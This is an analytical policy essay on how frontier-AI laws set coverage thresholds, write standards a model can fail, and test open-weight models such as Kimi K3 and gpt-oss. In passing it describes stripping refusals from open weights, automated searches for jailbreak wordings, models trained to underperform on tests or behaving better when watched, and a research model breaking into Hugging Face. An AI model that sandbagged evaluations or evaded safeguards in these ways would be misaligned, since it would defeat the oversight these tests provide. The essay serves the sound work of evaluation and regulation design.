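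The compute threshold goes out of date in two ways. As chips get cheaper, a growing number of harmless models cross it. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* puts the number of models above 10²⁶ operations at a handful now, with projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Meanwhile, better training methods let developers build dangerous models with less compute than the threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year (an invented rate), an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ in two years.

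The FRONTIER Act deals only with the first problem. The under secretary for AI security would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. The bill directs the under secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold, but only Congress could lower it.

Europe's threshold is more flexible because it creates only a presumption. A developer whose model is above 10²⁵ can argue that it lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold whose capabilities or impact match theirs. The Commission is also supposed to adjust the threshold as technology changes. In February 2026 it listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April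 it still had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were about to cross the threshold, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

### Revenue and development spending

A developer's revenue roughly indicates whether it can afford an auditor. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors defend their tiers on similar grounds. "Not every AI developer should be regulated the same way," Representative Scott Franklin argued in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That is a good reason to vary the paperwork, but revenue is a poor guide to what someone could do by misusing a model.

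The easiest way to avoid a revenue test is to give the model away. A company could also put its laboratory in a separate firm, which is why laws count affiliates. But the FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate covers companies linked "through an intermediary", so read literally, it leaves out a laboratory that its parent owns directly. Illinois avoids this by covering both direct and indirect control.

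Inflation erodes a dollar threshold slowly, but a young company can grow so fast that a multi-year total understates its current size. Suppose a developer that already meets the spending test earns $0.3 billion, $1.2 billion and $3 billion in successive years. Its 36-month total is $4.5 billion, so it is not yet "very large", although two years at its latest rate would bring in more than $5 billion. Illinois's calendar-year test also lags, since a developer whose sales for the year pass $500 million in February 2028 would not become "large" until January 2029.

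Development spending is a better guide to capability, since training a strong model costs money whether or not anyone pays for the result. The bill counts spending on training, modification, security and evaluation, however the company accounts for it. Including security and evaluation is a mistake, because more thorough testing would move a developer near the threshold closer to being regulated. A draft federal statute by Ball, the OpenAI strategist, uses standard accounting rules and is meant to separate frontier research from general overhead. This would be easier to audit, but it leaves more room to argue about which costs are "predominantly" for frontier research.

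A developer can stay below a spending threshold by using computers that a government or an investor lends it for free. As training gets cheaper, a billion dollars also buys a more dangerous model each year, so a growing number of dangerous models fall below a fixed threshold.

### Users and measured capability

The number of users measures how many people a model's faults could affect. An annex to the EU AI Act uses it as one ground for designating a model. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it has reached 10,000 registered business users in the Union. This is sensible for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but a model that can help make a virus could harm many people even if it had only one user.

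User counts also work badly for open weights, because the developer can't track copies and one download may serve a single student or a whole hospital. The developer of a closed model could also hide users by selling through resellers. A user threshold becomes outdated as AI use grows. A worse problem is that by the time an open model reaches the threshold, it is too late to withhold the weights.

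Measured capability is the criterion most closely tied to the danger. The June 2026 executive order uses it to cover models with hacking ability, though the benchmark is secret. A developer can avoid a capability trigger by testing half-heartedly or by training the model to do badly on the test. Capability tests also become outdated quickly, because an exercise can't distinguish between new models once most of them get full marks. The more basic problem is that someone has to test a model to find out whether the law requires it to be tested.

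### Europe's exemption for open-source models

Under the EU's exemption, some open-source developers need not keep technical documentation for the authorities, write separate documentation for companies that build on the model, or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's architecture and information on how to use it, as well as its weights, under a licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute the model freely. Charging for the model ends the exemption. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* gives the example of a licence that is free for hobbyists but not for businesses. Collecting users' personal data in return for access also counts as charging, unless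 the developer collects it only for security.

The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk. A start-up that publishes a small translation model trained with 10²⁴ operations can benefit from it, but for a model trained with more than 10²⁵, the start-up would first have to persuade the Commission that the model is less capable than expected for its compute.

### Four developers with equally capable models

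Suppose four developers each train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and the models are equally capable. Alder sells access to a closed model. Birch publishes its model's weights and belongs to a rich advertising company, whose revenue counts as Birch's. Cedar is a start-up that has raised billions from investors and publishes its weights for free. Elm is a foreign laboratory that also publishes its weights but earns some revenue from hosting its model. All four models are available in Illinois and the EU.

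| Developer | Revenue: last 36 months (last calendar year) | AI spending, last 36 months | FRONTIER Act duties | SB 315 duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $40 billion ($20 billion) | $50 billion | Model and incident reports, safety framework, annual audit, IVO | Model and incident reports, safety framework, annual audit |
| Birch | $400 billion ($150 billion) | $60 billion | Same as Alder | Same as Alder |
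| Cedar | $40 million ($25 million) | $3 billion | Model and incident reports | Model and incident reports |
| Elm | $900 million ($450 million) | $2 billion | Model and incident reports, safety framework, annual audit | Model and incident reports |

Under the EU AI Act, all four would have the full duties for models that pose systemic risk, whether or not they publish the weights.

Cedar spends three times the FRONTIER Act's minimum for a large developer, but the bill also sets a minimum for revenue, and Cedar falls short of it by a little over $10 million. It would therefore need no safety framework or auditor. Its public report on the model would give the release date, languages and intended uses, but it would have to include risk assessments only if Cedar had made them under a framework. Yet Cedar's model is as capable as Alder's, and anyone can remove its safeguards. If Cedar sold another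 $11 million of support contracts, it would become a large developer at the start of the next month and have 90 days to publish a framework and hire an auditor, even though its model had not changed.

Birch also gives its model away but has every duty that Alder has. Under the American texts, publishing a model does not itself change a developer's duties, and Cedar avoids them because it lacks sales. The effect of this depends on the revenue threshold. Few companies can spend billions for three years while earning less than $50 million, so the bill's lower tier would miss few developers. Its upper tier could miss a developer that spends $20 billion and earns $4.9 billion, and the Illinois text misses both Elm and Cedar. Changing "and" to "or" in the bill would put Cedar in the large tier. It would also bring in rich companies with small AI projects, but only if they had trained a model above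 10²⁶.

On paper, being foreign does not exempt Elm. Crowell & Moring read the state laws as covering any developer whose models people in those states can use, and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that Illinois requires no minimum level of activity in the state. But the FRONTIER Act counts only spending "in interstate or foreign commerce", a phrase that in American law normally means trade between states or with other countries. If Elm hired engineers and rented computers in its own country, its lawyers could argue that little of its $2 billion counted, and if they succeeded, Elm would drop to Cedar's level. If Elm had matched the others' capability with only 6 × 10²⁵ operations, neither American text would cover it, but Europe's would.

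Elm could try to avoid the European duties by excluding the EU in its terms of use. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a company outside the EU that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU would then take over as the model's provider. For example, a Singaporean phone maker that sells its phones in France could be responsible there for a model it didn't train.

### A quick screen before the deeper tests

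A capability screen would treat the four models alike. In 2024, Anthropic proposed testing in two stages. Companies would first run a fast, automated test for many kinds of danger, designed to err on the side of raising alarms. Any model that set off an alarm would get a slower examination, probably by human experts trying to draw out its most dangerous abilities.

Screening models before examining them fully saves money but misses some dangerous ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers release 200 models a year, ten of them dangerous. A screen costs $20,000 and a full examination $2 million, so examining every model fully would cost $400 million. If the screen catches 95% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of the rest, about 48 models need a full examination. The total cost falls to roughly $99 million, but the screen misses one dangerous model every two years. A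 more sensitive screen might catch 99% of the dangerous models and wrongly flag half of the rest. The total cost would then be about $214 million, and the screen would miss one dangerous model every ten years. For open-weight models, the more sensitive screen is probably worth the money, since nobody can correct a miss after release.

In the cheaper version, 38 harmless models a year go through a $2 million examination that clears them. If their developers have to pay, Cedar can afford it but a university can't. Anthropic warned in 2024 that expensive tests would drive out smaller developers, and it wanted governments to fund the bodies that oversee and validate testing. The public could reasonably pay for both the screens and the examinations that end in clearance, because it benefits from knowing that a model is harmless. The money could come from a levy on all large developers, whatever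 their own results. Refunding only the developers whose models pass would instead add to their incentive to game the test. The FRONTIER Act already charges large developers fees to cover the cost of registering them, but it doesn't set up a fund for screening.

A screen also needs a rule for which models must take it, or every hobbyist's model would have to. Compute is suited to this limited purpose. A government could screen every model above 10²⁵ operations, copy the Commission's power to call in suspicious models below that line, and use revenue to set how much organisational paperwork a developer must complete. It should also repeat a random sample of the screens itself before the models are released, since a company that runs its own test has an obvious reason to run it badly.

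### When someone else modifies the model

A rule that covers only the original developer leaves out people who modify a model after downloading it. Under the Commission's guidelines, which are not legally binding, a modifier becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the modifier can't find out the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the general threshold, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives as 10²³ floating-point operations for ordinary models and 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk. The new provider's documentation and copyright duties cover only the changes. Someone who modifies a systemic-risk model this heavily takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

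The rule protects the many companies that adapt a model for customer service or a neglected language. But it measures computing, and removing safeguards takes very little. Stripping the refusals from a recent Zhipu model can take a few thousand dollars of computing, which buys very roughly 10²¹ to 10²² operations. For Cedar's model, a third of the original compute is 10²⁶ operations, at least ten thousand times more. Another company could use 5 × 10²⁵ operations to teach Cedar's model to attack networks and still not meet the one-third criterion, even though that is five times the amount at which Europe presumes systemic risk.

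The American definitions don't make clear whether someone who fine-tunes a frontier model becomes a frontier developer. Both the FRONTIER Act and SB 315 count the original training run together with any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If a student fine-tunes Cedar's model on a laptop, the resulting model took more than 10²⁶ operations in total. Read literally, the definitions might make the student a frontier developer, with 72 hours to report serious incidents. The more natural reading is that a frontier developer must have done that much training itself, but then someone who makes the model far more dangerous with a small amount of compute has no duties.

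The bill's emergency orders have a similar gap. An order against a model would also cover its fine-tuned versions and later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It would not bind someone who had already modified the weights independently, even though it would cover their version of the model.

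A better trigger would be the modification's effect. Anyone who publishes or sells a version with its safeguards removed, or with a new dangerous ability, could be responsible for that change, however little compute it took. In close cases, the capability screen could help by comparing the modified version with the original. People who adapt a model for ordinary purposes would have no new duties unless their version scored markedly worse than the original. But fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's refusals, so a company that distributes its version widely should have to run the screen. Coverage rules can do little about people who modify a model privately, and a regulator can make only the original developer prepare for what they might do.

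## Writing a standard that a model can fail

Once legislators have decided whose models need testing, someone has to decide what result counts as a failure. Few of the documents called AI safety standards define this. Most describe how a developer should manage risk, and a developer could follow them closely and still release a dangerous model.

### Checking the procedure or checking the model

An auditor applying a procedure standard checks whether the developer manages risk in an orderly way, while a tester applying a performance standard checks whether the model stays below a stated level of danger.

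Commitment 8 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is a typical procedure requirement. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a developer must decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance. It must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. An auditor can check most of this with an organisation chart, a budget and some interviews. A performance requirement might instead be that a skilled attacker with 40 hours can't get a usable nerve-agent recipe out of the model. Testing this requires chemists, skilled attackers and a secure place to keep the answers.

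Procedure certificates are easier to issue for other reasons too. Auditing firms have decades of experience with quality management, and a certificate can stay valid when the developer releases a new model. Most importantly, nobody has to agree on how much danger is too much, but this also makes the certificate weaker evidence that a model is safe. A company could hold the required meeting, record its scientists' objections, overrule them, release the model and still qualify for the certificate.

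Procedure standards are still worth having, because testers look only for harms that someone has thought of. For example, a rule that developers must watch tests as they happen might have stopped OpenAI's research model from breaking into Hugging Face.

A required procedure can favour one form of release without mentioning it. For example, a rule that developers must monitor users would favour closed models. A limit on how dangerous a model may be lets each developer choose how to meet it. A common standard for open and closed models therefore has to be based mainly on how models perform against such limits.

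### The standards that exist in late 2026

| Document | Who wrote it | Does it limit a model's danger? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An international committee of national standards bodies | No | Published in December 2023; companies can get certificates |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST, the US standards agency | No | Voluntary guidance, first published in January 2023 |
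| European standards for the AI Act | A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies | The finished one does not | One in force, the rest in development |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Independent experts whom the Commission appointed | Yes, but each developer chooses the limit | Voluntary, published in July 2025 |
| Developers' safety frameworks | The developers | Sometimes, at a level the developer chooses | In use; some states require certain developers to publish one |

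ISO/IEC 42001 covers matters such as an organisation's AI policy, risk assessments and internal audits. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had a certificate. The certificate is evidence about how the company is run, but not about what any Claude model will do. The European Commission also found that the standard's goals and definitions did not match the quality management system that the EU's AI Act requires, and asked for a new standard.

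NIST's framework groups risk management under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST deliberately lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, so two developers could both follow the framework while one accepted a hundred times as much risk as the other.

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then a later one (European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, 2025). They adopted the first standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert). It is another procedure standard, covering governance, documentation and control over an AI system's life cycle, though CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says, "This standard changes everything." Early in 2026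 the standards bodies expected to finish several of the others only by April 2027, and the Commission was drafting fallback guidelines in case they were late again (CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*).

All ten areas concern high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standard for general-purpose models, so developers of models like Claude or Kimi K3 have only the code of practice to follow. If a company follows a standard that the Commission has approved, the law presumes that it complies unless the authorities prove otherwise, but a company that follows the code gets no such presumption.

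*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) came closest to setting a pass mark. As CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter, a developer must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, decide beforehand which tiers are acceptable, and release a model only if every systemic risk falls within them. The developer chooses the limit but can't quietly loosen it when a launch is near. A model can therefore fail, although the same model might fail at one company and pass at another.

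Developers must also report on a model to the EU's AI Office before putting it on the market, as the law firm BCLP notes. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. If the office compares developers' tiers and questions the loosest ones, it may gradually bring the tiers closer together.

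Developers' own frameworks usually work in two stages, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI companies. Staff first test whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability. If it has, they add safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which depends partly on how they plan to release the model and on "the broader risk landscape". The pass mark ought to be in this second stage, which is mostly a matter of judgment.

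*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 of these frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores measure what companies had written down by 2025, which may differ from how carefully they work. More seriously, the paper found that many commitments were too vague for outsiders to tell whether the companies had kept them. That would be a problem for the FRONTIER Act's yearly compliance audit, because an auditor can't easily show that a company broke a promise to take appropriate measures.

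### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

Under the FRONTIER Act, an independent verification organisation (IVO) would judge whether a very large developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The text before the U.S. House of Representatives defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also contribute to the incident in one of several listed ways, such as helping someone make a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

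Suppose two competent auditors assess the same model (the figures are invented). They agree that it will bring benefits of $20 billion a year and that the main danger is an engineered pandemic that kills a million people. They value a life at $13 million, close to the figure that US transport officials use, so the pandemic would cost $13 trillion. The first auditor thinks the model adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of such a pandemic, which is an expected cost of $1.3 billion a year, so the model passes. The second puts the added chance at 1 in 500, which is $26 billion a year, so the model fails. Neither estimate is foolish, because testers can find out how well a model explains a laboratory technique, but not how many people want to start a pandemic and lack only that explanation.

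The auditors could also disagree about the benefits. If customers could get $19 billion of the $20 billion from a rival model, the new one adds only $1 billion, and the first auditor would have to fail it too. The bill does not specify whether auditors should compare the model with its rivals or with having no model, or how they should value a model that its developer gives away. An auditor who measured benefits by sales would put them near zero for a free open-weight model, even if its users gained as much as a closed developer's paying customers.

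The bill does set a baseline for risk by excluding information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). This means a developer can't excuse its model's answers by pointing to an equally dangerous model, so the baseline doesn't rise with each release. But the bill's weapons clause covers only assistance that is "not publicly available", and a lawyer could argue that anything Kimi K3 will explain is already publicly available.

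Even if auditors agreed on every figure, break-even is a strange limit. A model worth $200 billion a year could cause an average of 15,000 deaths a year and still pass. Once the benefits exceed the risk, the developer doesn't have to do anything more, even if a cheap filter would halve the danger. British workplace law avoids the second problem by requiring employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable.

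Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), raises another objection in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. He points out that AI companies would do this weighing themselves when deciding whether to release a risky model. An IVO would review the decision, but perhaps months later, and only at the very largest companies.

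Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defends leaving technical standards out of the statute, arguing that today's criteria would soon be wrong. He is probably right about the statute, but someone still has to set the numbers. Under the bill, each organisation that applies for a licence as an IVO proposes its own benchmarks and methods. The under secretary for AI security must find each plan adequate, but could license two organisations whose plans lead to opposite verdicts on the same model.

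Assessors already have this difficulty. The Frontier Model Forum reports that results are hard to compare because there are no technical standards for testing dangerous capabilities. *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025) adds that assessors who are free to choose their methods can bias the outcome. Two competent auditors would probably agree about a model that can only write poetry and about one that designs viruses for anyone who asks. For models in between, their verdicts would depend heavily on their assumptions.

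The under secretary could fix much of this by regulation, since the bill calls for minimum requirements for assessments. Those requirements could list the scenarios to consider, specify the baseline, and replace the overall weighing with a separate limit for each kind of danger. Officials would still have to weigh benefits against risks, but they would do it once and in public, when they chose the limits.

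### What a clean test proves

Suppose officials require that a model give usable help with no more than 1% of dangerous requests. Testers have to infer the true failure rate from a sample. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on that rate is about 3/*n* (the 3 comes from ln 0.05 ≈ −3). If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%.

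With 300 clean trials, the bound is 1%, just enough to meet the limit, but a million similar requests could still produce up to 10,000 usable answers. With 30,000 clean trials, the bound falls to 0.01%, or up to 100 usable answers per million requests. Running 30,000 trials is easy if a computer can mark the answers, but an expert who needs half an hour for each would take 15,000 hours, more than seven years of full-time work.

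Tests of long tasks are usually much smaller. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts at a simulated attack on a corporate network, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 39% (a 90% confidence interval).

A pass mark of zero failures can also reject good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, would fail at least one of 300 trials about 26% of the time. A larger test that allows a few failures is fairer to the developer and slightly stricter on bad models. With 1,000 trials and up to four failures allowed, the same model passes more than 99% of the time. A model exactly at the 1% limit passes about 3% of the time, compared with 5% in the smaller test.

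The standard also has to limit retesting. If a developer privately tests 14 versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of 1%, there is about an even chance that at least one will complete 300 trials without a failure. The developer could then submit only that result. Testers should fix the number of trials in advance and count every attempt.

These calculations hold only for requests like the ones in the test. Testers might write 300 questions and ask each in 100 wordings. That makes 30,000 trials, but if the model treats all the wordings of a question alike, those trials give little more information than 300 would. Millions of users will write in languages the testers don't know, hold conversations that last for days and connect the model to unfamiliar software. Some models may behave better when they recognise a test.

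Attackers' prompts are even less like a random sample, because attackers look for failures on purpose. Suppose a model just meets a limit of 0.01%, so that one wording in 10,000 gets past its safeguards. An attacker whose program tries 30,000 random wordings has a 95% chance of finding one that works, by the same formula the testers used. The attacker can then reuse that wording and post it online, and the failure rate for everyone who copies it may be close to 100%. The developer of a closed model might notice the search and stop it, but nobody would notice a search run on a downloaded model.

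A standard could therefore also set a limit based on an attacker's effort. For example, ten skilled people might each get 40 hours and $10,000 of computing to make the model help with a specified attack. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the testers could also retrain the model. If all ten fail, the result is still weak statistically, because as many as 26% of similar attackers might succeed. But it is evidence about the attackers who matter most, and 30,000 automated questions may not provide that. A regulator would do well to require both kinds of test.

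### Who writes the limit and how it changes

Europe's system for making standards tends to mix the political choice of how much danger to accept with the mostly technical choice of how to measure it. Experts from industry, universities and civil society join the CEN and CENELEC committee through their national standards bodies, according to the European Commission. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft the standards.

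The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained about this process to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The two standards bodies are private and don't have to publish the names of the people involved or the minutes of their meetings, and the group argued that the Commission had not ensured a balance of interests (CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*). On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

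A large firm can influence a standard without breaking any rules, because it can pay staff to attend meetings for years, while a start-up may not be able to spare anyone. StandICT.eu, an EU-backed programme, has given more than 900 European experts a total of over €7 million for work on digital standards. That averages about €8,000 each, which might cover travel but not a salary. A large firm's experts can propose the tests it already runs, or a limit that its own model meets. Developers of closed models have a reason to define good practice as monitoring customers, while firms that profit from open models would benefit from arguing for a generous baseline.

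OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act in September 2026, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports. The endorsement is poor evidence that the bill favours OpenAI, because the bill's heaviest duties would fall on the largest companies. But a company of OpenAI's size can afford to comment on every rule the under secretary would later write. The under secretary should at least publish who proposed each limit, and test any draft on several companies' models before adopting it.

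Standards are also slow to write. A European standard takes six years on average, and in October 2026 the Commission proposed to cut this to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Developers would release several generations of models in that time. The experts who led the work on the code of practice's safety chapter needed only nine months, according to their statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

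Keeping the limit and the test in separate documents would help. Officials could leave a limit on help with biological weapons unchanged for years while a technical body replaced the questions every few months. The FRONTIER Act would do some of this by having the under secretary review the rules for developers' frameworks at least once a year, and by taking away an IVO's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written for an earlier draft, argues that private verifiers are more agile than a federal regulator. They may well be, but if each one updates its tests separately, their verdicts will differ more. King suggests that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could supply shared methods, which would reduce the differences.

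Anyone who revises a test also needs to know whether the new version is harder than the old one. The simplest way to find out is to run both versions on the same older models. Open-weight models suit this well because a tester can keep the weights and run them unchanged in 2030, whereas the developer of a closed model may have withdrawn or altered it by then.

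## Testing a model whose weights will be published

A limit on danger is of little use unless testers can tell whether a model exceeds it. Testing follows the same order for any model: define the harm, measure what the model can do, measure its safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and decide. In July 2026, British and American testers carried out several of these steps on Kimi K3 when Moonshot was about to publish the model's weights.

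### From a feared harm to a decision

"Cyberattack" is too vague to test, so CAISI and Britain's AISI broke it down into tasks. In one, the model had to write exploits, programs that take advantage of a known flaw in other software. In another, it had to carry out the 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

A definition of the harm should also specify how much skill the model would supply. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts 70 shorter hacking tasks by the experience a person would typically need. Eighteen require a technical background but little knowledge of security, and eight require ten or more years in the field. A model that solves only the easiest tasks offers an experienced criminal very little, while one that solves the hardest could give a beginner some of an expert's abilities.

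Testers then try to get the model's best performance, which they call elicitation. They give it clear instructions, suitable software, several attempts and plenty of computing power. For exploits, CAISI and AISI used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, including credit for partial progress. The most serious outcome is a full takeover, which means running code of the attacker's choice on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models averaged 20. Kimi K3 would have failed under a 30% limit on the overall score, but would probably have passed under a limit on full takeovers.

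AISI allowed each model 100 million tokens per attack on the simulated network. At advertised prices, an attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $1,000 could therefore make 11 attempts with either Anthropic model and about 840 with DeepSeek's. Equal token budgets allow a fair comparison of ability, but a test of danger should probably give a cheaper model more attempts.

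Testers measure safeguards separately, on the version the public will get. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block its attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals with little effort.

Estimating the remaining risk requires combining the two measurements. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals try to use a model for 1,000 attacks a year, that its safeguards let 2% of the attempts through, and that 30% of those succeed. That makes 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.3, or six successful attacks a year. With no working safeguards, there would be 300. Testers can measure the two percentages, but the number of attempts has to come from police, insurers and intelligence agencies. That number would probably rise once criminals learned that the safeguards were gone.

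Deciding then means comparing the total with a limit, which CAISI and AISI did not have for Kimi K3.

CAISI had earlier tested Kimi K2 Thinking, another Moonshot model, more broadly, on software engineering, science and mathematics as well as hacking. It also gave the model a "CCP alignment score", which concerns the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Some buyers will want to know that score, but a common safety standard should leave it out, because a regulator that can fail foreign models for their politics can also fail domestic ones for theirs.

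### What a determined user could make of the model

A tester of an open-weight model has to consider what somebody could turn the weights into, whereas a tester of a closed model can examine roughly what customers will get.

The calculation therefore leaves out filters, monitoring and account checks, and in effect refusals too. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the US military academy at West Point, describes a pilot test by the group Tech Against Terrorism in which open-weight models with their refusals removed had almost no guardrails left. In the invented example, the 2% rises to nearly 100%, and the developer can lower the total only by making the model itself worse at attacks.

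A user can modify a model so that it stops refusing to use abilities it already has, or train it further to make it better at a harmful task, and a thorough test covers both.

Before publishing its Inkling and Inkling-Small models, the American developer Thinking Machines trained versions that comply with harmful requests and tested them on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that these versions gave no new help in those areas and remained comparable to open-weight models already available. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release, and one of them, FAR.AI, concentrated on weapons and hacking. The company's summary gives conclusions without scores, but outsiders can repeat the work because they have the weights.

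OpenAI went further in 2025, before it released gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a well-equipped attacker might. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a threat and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they used capture-the-flag challenges, where a player has to break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

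Even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3. In both areas, OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", a danger level defined in its own safety policy. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that the larger gpt-oss model had not reached High. In biology, gpt-oss might add slightly to what other open-weight models could already do, though on most of the tests at least one of them scored about as well.

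This is good evidence about what attackers could have done with gpt-oss in August 2025. Few of them had training methods as good as OpenAI's, so if OpenAI could not train the model to reach High, most attackers probably couldn't either. It is weaker evidence about later years, because training methods improve while the published weights remain available.

A regulator that adopted this kind of test would have to set a budget for the simulated attack. OpenAI's model card calls for testing "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", which two honest testers could interpret very differently. Training away refusals is cheap, but a serious attempt to teach a model new skills could cost far more. The budget might depend on the harm. A criminal gang's budget is a sensible upper limit for ordinary fraud and hacking, but for biological weapons the tester should assume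 a richer attacker. A small developer could not carry out an attack of that size on its own model, so a government laboratory would probably have to do it.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

If users can train refusals away, a developer can instead try not to teach the model the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They filtered documents about subjects that could help someone make a biological weapon out of the training data for some of the models. To simulate an attack, they then retrained the filtered models on such documents for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens.

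The filtered models resisted this treatment more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after the main training. Those safeguards had often failed within a few dozen steps. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Testing such a model without web access might therefore make it look safer than it would be once a user connected it to the web. Kimi K3 is also about 400 times larger than the models in the experiment. Thinking Machines, which wants to pursue the method, accepts that a capable model may be able to work out for itself what the filter removed.

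Moonshot tried something similar with hacking. When it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said that it had removed cyberattack material from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Kimi K3 had scored 33%, so the removal undid 9.5 points of a 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth.

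The effect may be so small for at least two reasons. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model is Kimi K3 with a great deal of further training, so leaving material out of that training would not erase what Kimi K3 had already learned. Hacking also overlaps with ordinary programming, which Moonshot was working hard to improve. Biology may be different. Thinking Machines suspects that much dangerous biological knowledge consists of particular laboratory findings, which a model learns from particular documents and can't easily work out by general reasoning. If so, filtering is a more promising safeguard against biological weapons than against cyberattacks, though two cases with different methods don't prove it.

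In December, AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on new simulated networks with stronger security measures than its earlier ones. It published the overall finding in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Martin (2026) reports the scores in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. On a small company network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither completed the attack on the most difficult network, though two newer OpenAI models had. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, and the networks had no human defenders.

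AISI did not have to modify Kimi K3.1 Pro to get these results. The model refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. Anthropic limits access to Mythos 5 so that it can watch for and block dangerous requests, but anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot probably made its model less dangerous, and it chose to publish both scores. But the example shows why a standard should judge the ability that remains and give no credit for the amount removed.

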